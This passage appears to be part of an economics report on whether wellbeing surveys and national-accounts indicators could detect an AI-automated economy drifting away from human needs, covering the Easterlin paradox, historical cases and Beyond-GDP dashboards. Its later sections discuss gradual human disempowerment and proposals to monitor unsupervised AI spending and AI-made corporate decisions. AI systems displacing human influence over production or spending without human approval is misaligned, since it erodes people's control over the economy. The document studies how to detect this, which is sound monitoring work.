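Comparisons between countries gave unclear results. West Germany's output per head was about 14 times Nigeria's, but its average ladder score was 5.3, compared with 4.8 in Nigeria. Within countries, the gap between the highest and lowest status groups averaged 1.8 points.

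Easterlin later accepted that richer countries are happier on average. The modern paradox is that richer people and countries are happier at any given time, but long-run growth in income brings no matching growth in happiness. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, traces how the claim changed as data accumulated. Easterlin added more rich countries in 1995 and poorer ones in 2010, when he also clarified that he meant trends over at least ten years.

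### The slope of satisfaction on income

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) argued in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* that Easterlin had too little data to rule out a link between income and satisfaction. They related satisfaction to the logarithm of income, so equal percentage increases in income count as equal steps. Going from $500 to $600 a year should raise satisfaction as much as going from $50,000 to $60,000. The slope is the rise in satisfaction when the natural logarithm of income rises by one, which happens when income is multiplied by about 2.7. Doubling income raises the logarithm by 0.69, so it should raise satisfaction by 0.69 times the slope.

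Reanalysing the ladder scores from around 1960 this way gave a slope of 0.36 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.4. Easterlin's data were therefore consistent with both no effect and a large one. Newer surveys of many more countries gave similar slopes with far smaller margins of error, and the line did not flatten among rich countries.

The next table adds two later studies. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, compared people within countries. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used 1.5 million Gallup interviews from 2009 to 2019 and reported results in ladder points. A standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, is about two ladder points.

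| Source | Comparison | Slope | Effect of doubling income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Wolfers | Countries, World Values Survey | 0.40 standard deviations | 0.28 |
| Stevenson and Wolfers | Countries, Gallup | 0.42 standard deviations | 0.29 |
| Sacks and colleagues | People within countries | 0.22 to 0.28 standard deviations | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Oparina and colleagues | Countries | 0.75 ladder points | 0.52 |
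| Oparina and colleagues | People within countries, with controls such as health and employment | 0.40 ladder points | 0.28 |

These slopes matter because Easterlin's preferred explanation was that people judge their income against other people's. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on income y and on the national average ȳ:

satisfaction = a × ln(y) + b × ln(y/ȳ)

The slope of wellbeing against income within a country reflects both absolute and relative income, because people there are compared with the same national average. The slope between countries reflects only absolute income, because the average person in each country earns the average. If only relative income mattered, rich countries would be no happier than poor ones. But the slope between countries is at least as large as the slope within them, which leaves little room for an effect of relative income. Sacks and colleagues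 also found a similar slope when they followed countries over time, though that estimate is less precise.

Rich countries differ from poor ones in much besides income, which weakens this argument. When Oparina and colleagues controlled for five social variables (social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption), the slope between countries fell from 0.62 to 0.35. Among rich countries it fell from 1.14 to 0.22, which they could not distinguish from zero. Growth may have paid for the better health and support, in which case some of their effect on wellbeing is due to growth. But O'Connor describes Easterlin's alternative explanation, that the countries that industrialised first were also the first to adopt safety nets and worker protections, and that these policies made people happier.

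### Long trends and transition countries

In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2022) replied that critics rely on comparisons at one point in time or on short-term fluctuations. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so any short series will show it moving with GDP, which can happen even if growth has no lasting effect. As an invented example, suppose satisfaction falls by 0.02 points for each 1% that GDP falls, but rises by only 0.005 points for each 1% that GDP grows. If GDP falls 4% and then grows 16%, it ends 11% higher, while satisfaction drops by 0.08 points and then only regains what it lost. O'Connor cites studies that found this kind of asymmetry.

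Formerly communist countries cause a similar problem. In many of them, surveys began only after the collapse of communism, when incomes and happiness had already fallen. The later rise in both may be a recovery from that collapse. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore analysed 13 such countries separately. Without these countries, the relationship between long-run growth and happiness in the World Values Survey disappeared.

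O'Connor also cites Nigeria, where GDP per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell. But Stevenson and Wolfers had warned that the early World Values Survey samples in Nigeria, India and China consisted largely of educated people and city dwellers. If later samples included more poor people, average satisfaction could fall without anyone becoming less satisfied.

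Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a large effect. According to O'Connor, even the largest relationship that he and Easterlin estimated implies that raising the growth rate by one percentage point would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Over a century, that extra growth would make income about 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been, so the slope is about one point per log unit of income. This is larger than the slope of 0.75 that Oparina and colleagues found between countries. Easterlin and O'Connor's other estimates are smaller, and some are close to zero, but their largest one is not evidence that growth does little for happiness.

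Year-to-year data on countries have not settled whether growth raises wellbeing in rich ones. Oparina and colleagues found that growth raised wellbeing significantly in low-income countries, with a slope of about 0.9, or 1.1 with the social variables included. For high-income countries, the slope with those variables was 0.27, with a range of roughly −0.6 to 1.1. That range includes both zero and the 0.40 they found between individuals.

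### Why satisfaction might not keep up with income

Comparison and adaptation are the oldest explanations. Comparison means that a pay rise makes you happier only if your neighbours don't get one too, while adaptation means that you get used to the higher income and start to want more. Easterlin's evidence that people's standards rise with income came partly from what they hoped for. An Indian skilled worker earning $30 a month wanted a bicycle and perhaps a radio, while an American wanted a new car and a boat. Estimates of a minimum comfortable budget in New York had also stayed at about half of output per head throughout the century.

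Later evidence suggests that adaptation is at most partial. Oparina and colleagues note that studies of Swedish lottery winners and Chinese identical twins found effects of income close to their own estimates. But a lottery winner also moves ahead of the neighbours, so the Swedish result does not rule out the possibility that people judge their income against other people's. In long-running surveys that follow the same people in Britain, Australia and Germany, reported wellbeing rises with income only a quarter to a half as steeply as when researchers pool everyone's answers. Adaptation could explain some of that gap, but so could cheerful people earning more, or errors in reported income, which distort changes in income more than levels.

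The ladder also stops at 10, while income can rise indefinitely. This limit probably does not matter yet for national averages. The average in high-income countries was 6.7, and at 0.28 points per doubling, income would have to double almost twelve times for the average to reach 10.

Limited scales do seem to explain a well-known claim about emotions. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day feelings stopped improving above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later used a phone app to ask people how they felt at that moment, and found no such plateau. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the app data with Barbara Mellers in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). For most people, feelings kept improving with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest the improvement sped up. Feelings levelled off only for the unhappiest fifth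 or so, at around $100,000. The earlier survey had used yes-or-no questions to which most people already gave the happy answer, so it could not register further improvement. O'Connor points out that these studies all compare people at one time and do not show what happens when a whole country grows richer.

People may also change what they mean by a 7. If the best life they can imagine improves along with their own, they may keep giving the same score even though they are better off. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik test this in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026), using old American surveys in which people rated their past lives as well as their present lives. Someone who answers 7 now and remembers the past as a 5 is reporting an improvement, even if the national average was 7 then too. After correcting for shifting standards, Prati and Senik find that Americans' wellbeing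 rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The correction depends on how well people remember their earlier lives, and they may underrate the past. O'Connor replies that average happiness has changed durably in many countries, so shifting standards can't always cancel out real changes.

Growth can also have side effects, such as pollution, congestion and weaker communities, that offset its benefits. O'Connor cites research finding that, across 46 countries, growth was more likely to accompany rising happiness where inequality did not rise and people's trust in one another did not fall. This finding is directly relevant to an AI boom whose profits go mainly to a few owners.

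### Recent trends

Over the past twenty years, many rich countries have become less happy while their economies grew. The World Happiness Report (2026) compares how people rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 in 2023–2025 with how they rated them in 2006–2010. Average scores fell significantly in fifteen Western industrial countries and rose significantly in four.

The change among young people is much larger. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the average score of people under 25 fell by 0.86 points. With a slope of 0.40, income would have to fall by 88% to cause that drop, so lower incomes cannot be the main reason. The report examines social media as a possible cause. But under-25s became happier in 85 of 136 countries, and Gallup lists Serbia, Bulgaria and Latvia among those with the largest gains.

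The United States ranked 23rd for happiness in 2026. FOX6's *World's happiest countries 2026 revealed; here's where US ranks* (2026) notes that the country's rank the year before, 24th, was its lowest ever. Moving up one place is little evidence of how Americans' lives changed, because a country's rank also depends on other countries' scores.

### What a survey could detect

GDP doubles in the example economy between Year 1 and Year 10. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of household income, the effect on satisfaction depends on how much of that growth reaches households. The next table compares the possible effects with survey error and with an ordinary swing in American answers. The survey error is calculated for 1,000 interviews a year and a standard deviation of 1.94, which Oparina and colleagues report for high-income countries. Real samples are somewhat less precise.

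| | Change in average ladder score |
|---|---|
| Household income doubles, slope of 0.40 | +0.28 |
| Household income doubles, slope of 0.10 to 0.20 | +0.07 to +0.14 |
| Household income doubles, only relative income matters | 0 |
| GDP doubles, household income flat | 0 |
| Survey error, comparing two single years | ±0.17 |
| Survey error, comparing two three-year averages | ±0.10 |
| US average, 1959 to 1963 | −0.4 |

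The slopes of 0.10 to 0.20 are a quarter to a half of 0.40, as in the surveys that follow the same people.

A rise of 0.28 is large enough to distinguish from survey error, but it is smaller than the American fall of 0.4 in four years, which Easterlin treated as part of a swing with no clear trend. If household income grew 2% a year, it would take 35 years to double, and satisfaction would rise by only 0.008 points a year. Changes in the survey can also matter. Stevenson and Wolfers cite evidence that small changes in question order led to large changes in the happiness Americans reported.

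If 30 countries each had random swings of 0.4, averaging across them would reduce the swings to about 0.07. But AI is likely to affect many countries at once, as are other influences on happiness such as pandemics and social media, so the countries' swings would not cancel out as neatly.

Even if reported wellbeing were measured perfectly, a flat trend during economic growth would be hard to interpret. Households might have received none of the growth, or their incomes might have doubled while they compared themselves with neighbours whose incomes had also doubled. Household accounts are a much better way to distinguish these cases because they record income directly.

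Wellbeing surveys are also insensitive to how income is shared. In the example economy, everyone outside the richest tenth has 14% less cash income by Year 10, while the richest tenth has 17% more. With a slope of 0.40, the poorer nine-tenths would be 0.06 points less satisfied and the national average would fall by 0.05, changes too small for any ordinary survey to detect.

### What it would catch and what it would miss

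Wellbeing surveys are more useful for detecting harms other than lost income. Oparina and colleagues found that unemployed people rated their lives 0.45 points lower than others with the same household income, health and education. If AI put people out of work and the government replaced all their lost wages, their household income would not fall, but wellbeing surveys might still show a loss.

Their comparison between countries gives a rough idea of how large such effects could be for a whole population. Each row below shows the change in average score associated with a ten-percentage-point change, holding GDP and the other factors constant.

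| Change in the share of people | Change in average ladder score |
|---|---|
| 10 points more are unemployed | −0.23 |
| 10 points fewer have someone to rely on | −0.17 |
| 10 points more have health problems that limit them | −0.13 |
| 10 points fewer feel free to choose how they live | −0.13 |

If all four happened together, the average would fall by about 0.66, more than twice the gain from doubling household income. These are correlations, and countries with high unemployment have other troubles too. By the estimate for individuals, ten points more unemployment would lower the national average by only 0.045. The larger figure may include the worries of people who still have jobs. A society where few people needed to work might also attach less shame to unemployment, which would make both estimates too high.

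The surveys can reveal problems that GDP and household income miss, such as the decline in ladder scores among young people in the four English-speaking countries. Researchers need other evidence to find the cause.

People could also lose their influence over production without becoming dissatisfied, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. When the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked Americans around 1960 about their hopes, 65% mentioned economic matters, 48% health, 47% family and only 2% politics. Easterlin considered whether power makes people happy, but preferred to explain happiness by comparison with others, partly because people answer in terms of such personal concerns. O'Connor cites a study which found that the ladder question makes people think about power and wealth more than a plain question about satisfaction does. But those thoughts are about their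 own position, and if everyone lost influence to automated firms together, nobody would fall behind their neighbours.

Suppose families live comfortably on payments from a government that taxes AI-run firms. They have good health care and plenty of time with friends, and their average wellbeing score is 7. The score could stay at 7 for years while the firms came to make every decision about what the economy produces. If the payments were then cut, the score would drop, but by then the families would have no wages to fall back on and the firms would no longer need their work.

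## Indicators of an economy turning away from human needs, tested on past cases

Families who live on payments from automated firms might report no loss of wellbeing until somebody cuts the payments. Earlier warnings would have to come from figures on what the economy produces and who receives it. Economists can test such figures on countries where households' share of output once fell sharply and the outcome is known.

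### Five candidate indicators

The last column of the table refers to the United States.

| Indicator | Possible early sign | What could fool it | How often new figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption share | Firms' purchases outgrow households' | Investment booms, wars, profit shifting, imported equipment | Quarterly |
| Median real consumption compared with NDP | Typical households get little of the growth | Errors in price indexes, free services, borrowing | Yearly for the median, monthly for the average |
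| Share of energy and land serving households | Automated firms take more of what is scarce | More efficient homes, broad industry classes | Monthly for energy use, about every five years for land |
| Prices of necessities relative to wages | Firms outbid people for land and energy | Price controls, bad harvests, income from other sources | Monthly |
| Healthy life expectancy | Lost income or failing services damage health | Epidemics, slow response | Yearly at best, often years late |

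If automated firms competed with people for resources, the prices of necessities would probably be the first indicator to change. Suppose food, rent and power cost $1,500 a month and the median worker earns $25 an hour, so the bill takes 60 hours' pay. If the bill rises to $1,800 and the wage to $26, it takes about 69 hours. Wages become a poor measure once people live mainly on dividends or benefits, so statisticians should also compare the bill with median household income.

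The gap between median consumption and NDP builds up slowly. If NDP grows 4% a year and median consumption 1%, NDP is 48% higher after ten years and median consumption only 10% higher. It isn't possible to tell from the gap alone whether the additional output went to richer households or into new machines.

Energy and land are physical quantities, so price indexes cannot distort them. But a family that insulates its home uses less energy and is no worse off. Data centres occupy little land compared with farms, so the national land figure would barely move even if housing near them became unaffordable. Monthly energy data cover only direct use, and tracing indirect use to households depends on input-output tables that are several years old.

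### Four countries where households' share fell

The Soviet figures below are the economist Abram Bergson's estimates, and the others come from official accounts. All are rounded.

| | Household consumption share | Real output | Real consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–37 | 80% to 53% | +60% | About 0 |
| United States, 1939–44 | 72% to 48% | +90% | +10% |
| Ireland, 2014–15 | 45% to 35% | +26% | +3% |
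| China, 2000–10 | 47% to 35% | +170% | +90% |

Consumption per person equals the household consumption share multiplied by output per person. When the share falls from 47% to 35%, output per person must therefore grow by 34% for people to consume as much as before. In China it grew about 2.6-fold, so consumption nearly doubled. In the Soviet Union it needed to grow by 51% and grew by roughly that much, so people on average gained nothing. (The rule is only approximate when consumer prices move differently from other prices, as they did in the United States and Ireland.)

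The consumption share alone would have signalled more danger in China in 2010, at 35%, than in the Soviet Union in 1937, at 53%. Yet Chinese life expectancy rose from 71 to 75 between the censuses of 2000 and 2010. Household consumption shrank as a share of the Chinese economy while living standards rose quickly. Households might have gained even more if less had gone into investment, but their growing consumption showed that production was still serving them.

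Ireland's fall came from multinationals moving intellectual property there, and dividing household consumption by GNI\* instead of GDP avoids most of the false alarm.

The wartime fall in the American consumption share was real, because the government was buying ships and aircraft. Official figures still show consumption per person rising, since people who had been unemployed found work, but price controls and rationing make those figures doubtful. Necessities looked affordable relative to wages, but nobody could buy new cars at the official price because factories had stopped making them for civilians. The economist Robert Higgs argues that official price indexes missed a lot of inflation and that consumption fell during the war. By 1947 the consumption share was back to about 65%.

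In Britain, consumption per person fell by about 15% during the Second World War, but infant mortality in England and Wales also fell, from 53 deaths per thousand births in 1938 to 45 in 1944. Rationing that gave mothers and children priority for milk probably helped. Health can improve while consumption falls if a government protects the most important needs.

Of the four cases, only the Soviet one warranted an alarm about living standards, and even there the averages are misleading. Comparing 1928 with 1937 skips the famine of 1932–33, which killed several million people while the state was taking grain from villages to feed cities and pay for imported machinery. The economist Robert Allen later produced more favourable estimates of consumption in the late 1930s, but they don't change what happened during the famine.

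Figures on what industry produced gave a clearer picture. In official Soviet statistics, producer goods such as steel and machine tools rose from about 40% of industrial output in 1928 to 61% in 1940. Much of that steel went into weapons or equipment for making more steel. The weapons later helped defeat a German invasion, so even this output was of some use to people, though they had no say in what was produced.

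In the later Soviet decades, health data were a better guide than output to how well the economy served people. Men's life expectancy fell from about 66 in the mid-1960s to about 62 around 1980, while measured output kept growing. The government responded by withholding the life expectancy figures for years. It had earlier suppressed the 1937 census, which counted fewer people than Stalin expected. An indicator is useful only if someone independent can publish it, and an official series that suddenly stops deserves suspicion.

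Four cases are a small sample, and in all of them governments and firms still needed workers. The cases are better evidence about false alarms than about how a highly automated economy would behave.

### Welfare as a single number

Economists have tried to combine several of these indicators into one. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine someone who will live as a random person in a country, without knowing how rich they will be or how long they will live. Their measure, λ, is the fraction of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States as good as a random life in the other country. In its simplest form, with e for life expectancy, c for average consumption and l for leisure,

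log λ = u(e − e_US)/e_US + log(c/c_US) + v(l) − v(l_US) − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

Here v(l) is the value of leisure and time spent on work at home, σ² measures how unequal consumption is, and u is the value of a year of life in the other country. The comparison with France uses figures for around 2005.

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per person, including government | 60 | 100 |
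| Life expectancy | 80 years | 77 years |
| Hours worked per person in a year | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality of consumption (σ) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare | 92 | 100 |

In the simple formula, the inequality term is −½(0.42² − 0.54²), or 0.058, which raises France from 60 to about 64. The full calculation uses household surveys and gives inequality a larger effect. There, longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each add roughly 10 points.

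Jones and Klenow applied the full method to 13 countries and found a correlation of 0.98 between welfare and GDP per person, although the two typically differed by around 35%. The correlation is high because the sample compares rich countries with poor ones. Welfare and GDP per person could still diverge within a single automated economy.

A much simpler index appeared in June 2026. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, adjusts GDP per person for inequality and prices, and compares the result with 2010:

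GAGI = [(1 − G) × GDP per person ÷ P] ÷ [the same expression for 2010]

G is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it, and P is the consumer price index. Kandasamy finds that GAGI has grown more slowly than GDP per person in all G7 countries, and that the gap widened after 2022 as AI investment accelerated.

Most of that gap is probably inflation. The GDP figures are already in constant prices, so dividing them by consumer prices removes inflation a second time. Suppose nominal GDP per person rises 80% while all prices rise 50%. Real GDP per person is up 20%, but GAGI falls to 0.80 even if inequality hasn't changed. Kandasamy replies that consumer prices cover a different basket from GDP prices. That would justify correcting only for the difference between the two indexes, which is zero in this example. Kandasamy acknowledges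 not having yet tried dividing nominal GDP by consumer prices alone. In the United States, consumer prices rose about 26% between January 2019 and January 2025, which lowers GAGI by about 21%. The rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.400 to 0.418 lowers it by only 3%.

*Counting What Counts*, published in May 2026 by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, describes an index that starts from household disposable income instead of GDP. The index would adjust income downwards for countries that are more unequal than a fixed reference level, and upwards for countries that are more equal. A second option would also reduce the figure for poor health or a bad environment. The group did not agree on either option.

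The next table applies these measures to the example economy with AI services. It assumes constant prices, population, working hours and life expectancy, and equal incomes within the richest tenth and within the rest.

| Measure | Year 10 (Year 1 = 100) |
|---|---|
| GDP | 200 |
| Kandasamy's GAGI | 177 |
| NDP | 144 |
| Average household cash income | 100 |
| Jones and Klenow's welfare measure | 89 |
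| Household cash income, adjusted by 1 − G | 88 |

The Gini coefficient for cash income rises from 0.35 to 0.425, which lowers any total it adjusts by about 12%. The choice of total matters far more. An index that starts from GDP rises by 77% in an economy where households consume no more than before, while one that starts from household income or consumption falls.

The same objection applies to gross national sustainable development, a headline figure that the UN Economist Network proposes in *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026). It combines an improved GDP with an index of living standards, which the World Economic Forum (2026) describes as the view from the median household. If the living-standards index followed median cash income and the two parts had equal weight in a geometric mean, the headline figure would rise by 31% by Year 10, even though the median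 household's income would fall by 14%. Publishing the two parts separately would be more informative.

### One number or a dashboard

The expert group's main proposal is a dashboard of 31 indicators, close to half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It covers peace and human rights, present wellbeing, inequality, and the resources left for the future. Household disposable income per person, healthy life expectancy, the income Gini and the wealth share of the richest 1% are among the indicators that would help detect an economy turning away from people.

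The dashboard has no indicator of how much output reaches households. It includes the net stock of produced capital as a sign that a country can sustain its wellbeing. That stock grows rapidly in the example economy, so the dashboard would count machines that only make more machines as an improvement. Several indicators also arrive late, with average delays of two to four years according to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, while GDP comes out every quarter.

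Governments have not agreed on whether to use one number or many. By late August they and other organisations had sent the UN more than 160 submissions. According to a paper based on these, summarised by the United Nations (2026), some respondents favoured no headline number, some a few, and others a single index. In November the diplomats leading the process set out a roadmap towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries already use their own dashboards. Britain tracks 59 wellbeing indicators, and Mexico has matched 21 of the expert group's 31 indicators to its own statistics.

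The best argument for a single number is that people will use it. The expert group notes that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. *‘Beyond GDP’ Requires Replacement Not Just Additional Metrics* (2026) argues that a better total should replace GDP, because the separate indicators would then conflict less with the headline figure. The paper also compares candidate replacements by how similar to GDP people would find them, as a guide to which could succeed.

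A total can hide a loss in one place behind a gain in another. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes critical thresholds, below which gains elsewhere could not offset a shortfall. Cheaper entertainment, for example, could not compensate for families being unable to afford food. This is sensible for necessities, though somebody would still have to choose the thresholds.

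*On dashboards and indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2026) recommends choosing a single indicator first and using it to decide what belongs on the dashboard, rather than treating the two as alternatives. This is a good way to judge social progress because it stops a committee from adding statistics just because its members like them, but it would leave out too much for early warning. A dashboard built from Jones and Klenow's formula would cover consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy, but not what new factories are for. The factories would already be running by the time any of those four measures worsened.

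### What disempowerment trackers follow

Kulveit and colleagues want to monitor causes as well as results. They would measure labour's share of GDP, an AI share counted separately from labour and capital, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Outside the economy, they suggest measuring how much popular culture people still create, how complex legislation has become, and how involved AI is in lobbying.

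Labour's share of income is the only one of the economic measures with a long official record. It has fallen to a record low, which is the direction expected if the economy were turning away from human needs. Nobody publishes regular figures for unsupervised spending. Measuring it would require an arbitrary cut-off, as does counting agent requests in the table of AI use.

A high figure would not necessarily mean people had lost out, because agents can also buy things people need. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, or at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. A website called *Tracking AI Influence* has since begun to gather measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

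The most developed tracker measures signs of explosive growth rather than disempowerment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 American indicators and compares their recent values with thousands of simulated paths. The simulations use each indicator's ups and downs before 2020 but hold its trend flat from 2010. A value higher than 95% of the paths counts as strong evidence of transformation, and a value higher than 80% to 95% of them counts as mild evidence.

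In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw no decisive sign of transformation. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. Both had continued a long rise. Because the simulations stay flat after 2010, an indicator can reach the strong category without rising any faster than before.

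Two of the neutral indicators are more relevant to machine-to-machine production. They measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across its whole supply chain. Suppose a device sells for $100 and contains $60 of parts. The assembler divides its $40 of value added equally between workers and capital. The parts maker, which has no suppliers, pays 30% of its $60 to workers and 70% to capital. Capital then receives $20 from the assembler and $42 from the parts maker, or 62% of the device's price.

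If this share reached 100%, machines could reproduce themselves without any paid work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that the share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, so there was no sign of this happening by mid-2026. The share is a good measure of whether production still requires people, but not of whom production serves, since a fully automated bakery would also score 100% while feeding people.

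### Reading the indicators together

Year 10 of the example economy looks alarming on several measures. The household consumption share has halved to 40%, average consumption hasn't grown in nine years, and everyone outside the richest tenth has 14% less cash income. Inequality has clearly risen. But the Year 10 accounts cannot show whether the 120 of investment is a boom that will later benefit households. The next table shows three ways the economy could develop by Year 15, again at constant prices.

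| | Year 10 | Boom pays off | Gains go to the richest | Production detached from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 200 | 220 | 220 | 300 |
| Investment | 120 | 80 | 80 | 220 |
| Household consumption | 80 | 140 | 140 | 80 |
| Household consumption share | 40% | 64% | 64% | 27% |
| Consumption outside the richest tenth | 38 | 66 | 38 | 38 |
| Part of Year 10 investment traced to goods for households | Unknown | 75% | 75% | 10% |

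GDP is highest in the economy that does least for people. The consumption share distinguishes that economy from the other two, but it fails to detect the problem when the richest tenth take all the gains. Consumption outside the richest tenth does detect it, but cannot distinguish between the two bad outcomes because it is 38 in both. Statisticians therefore need both measures to tell the three outcomes apart.

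They would have to wait until Year 15 to do so, but the last row could serve as a warning in Year 10. To fill in that row, they would combine data on who uses new computing and electricity with the supply tables, and trace sales through several stages. The Soviet figures for producer goods were a crude version of this. The estimate would be rough, but good enough to distinguish 75% from 10%.

The hours of pay needed to buy necessities would be a useful fourth indicator, because the figure is available monthly and would show whether flat total spending hides growing hardship. If the detached economy's automated firms drove up the price of power and land, families might still spend 38 in total but have to give up other things to pay the rent. Data on healthy life expectancy arrive too late to serve as a warning, but they are a good check on the other indicators, as they were in the late Soviet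 Union.

How long to wait before calling a boom a failure depends on how long the things firms are buying will last. Chinese railways and apartment blocks could reasonably take decades to make up for the consumption people gave up to build them, but servers that last five years cannot take that long. If household consumption hasn't risen by Year 15, the servers bought in Year 10 have worn out without visibly benefiting households, unless they helped to make something longer-lasting, such as a medicine. A firm could claim this exception for each new generation of servers, so it makes sense to set the deadline when the equipment is bought.

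These readings would be hardest to interpret if everyone's consumption grew slowly while firms' purchases grew much faster. If consumption rose from 80 to 100 by Year 15 and GDP rose to 300, the consumption share would fall to 33% although nobody had become poorer. China's figures looked similar in the 2000s, and its consumption share later recovered to about 40%. A similar recovery in an automated economy would depend on people still being able to redirect its investment. A record of how much firms spend without any person's approval would help show whether they could, even if the definition were arbitrary.
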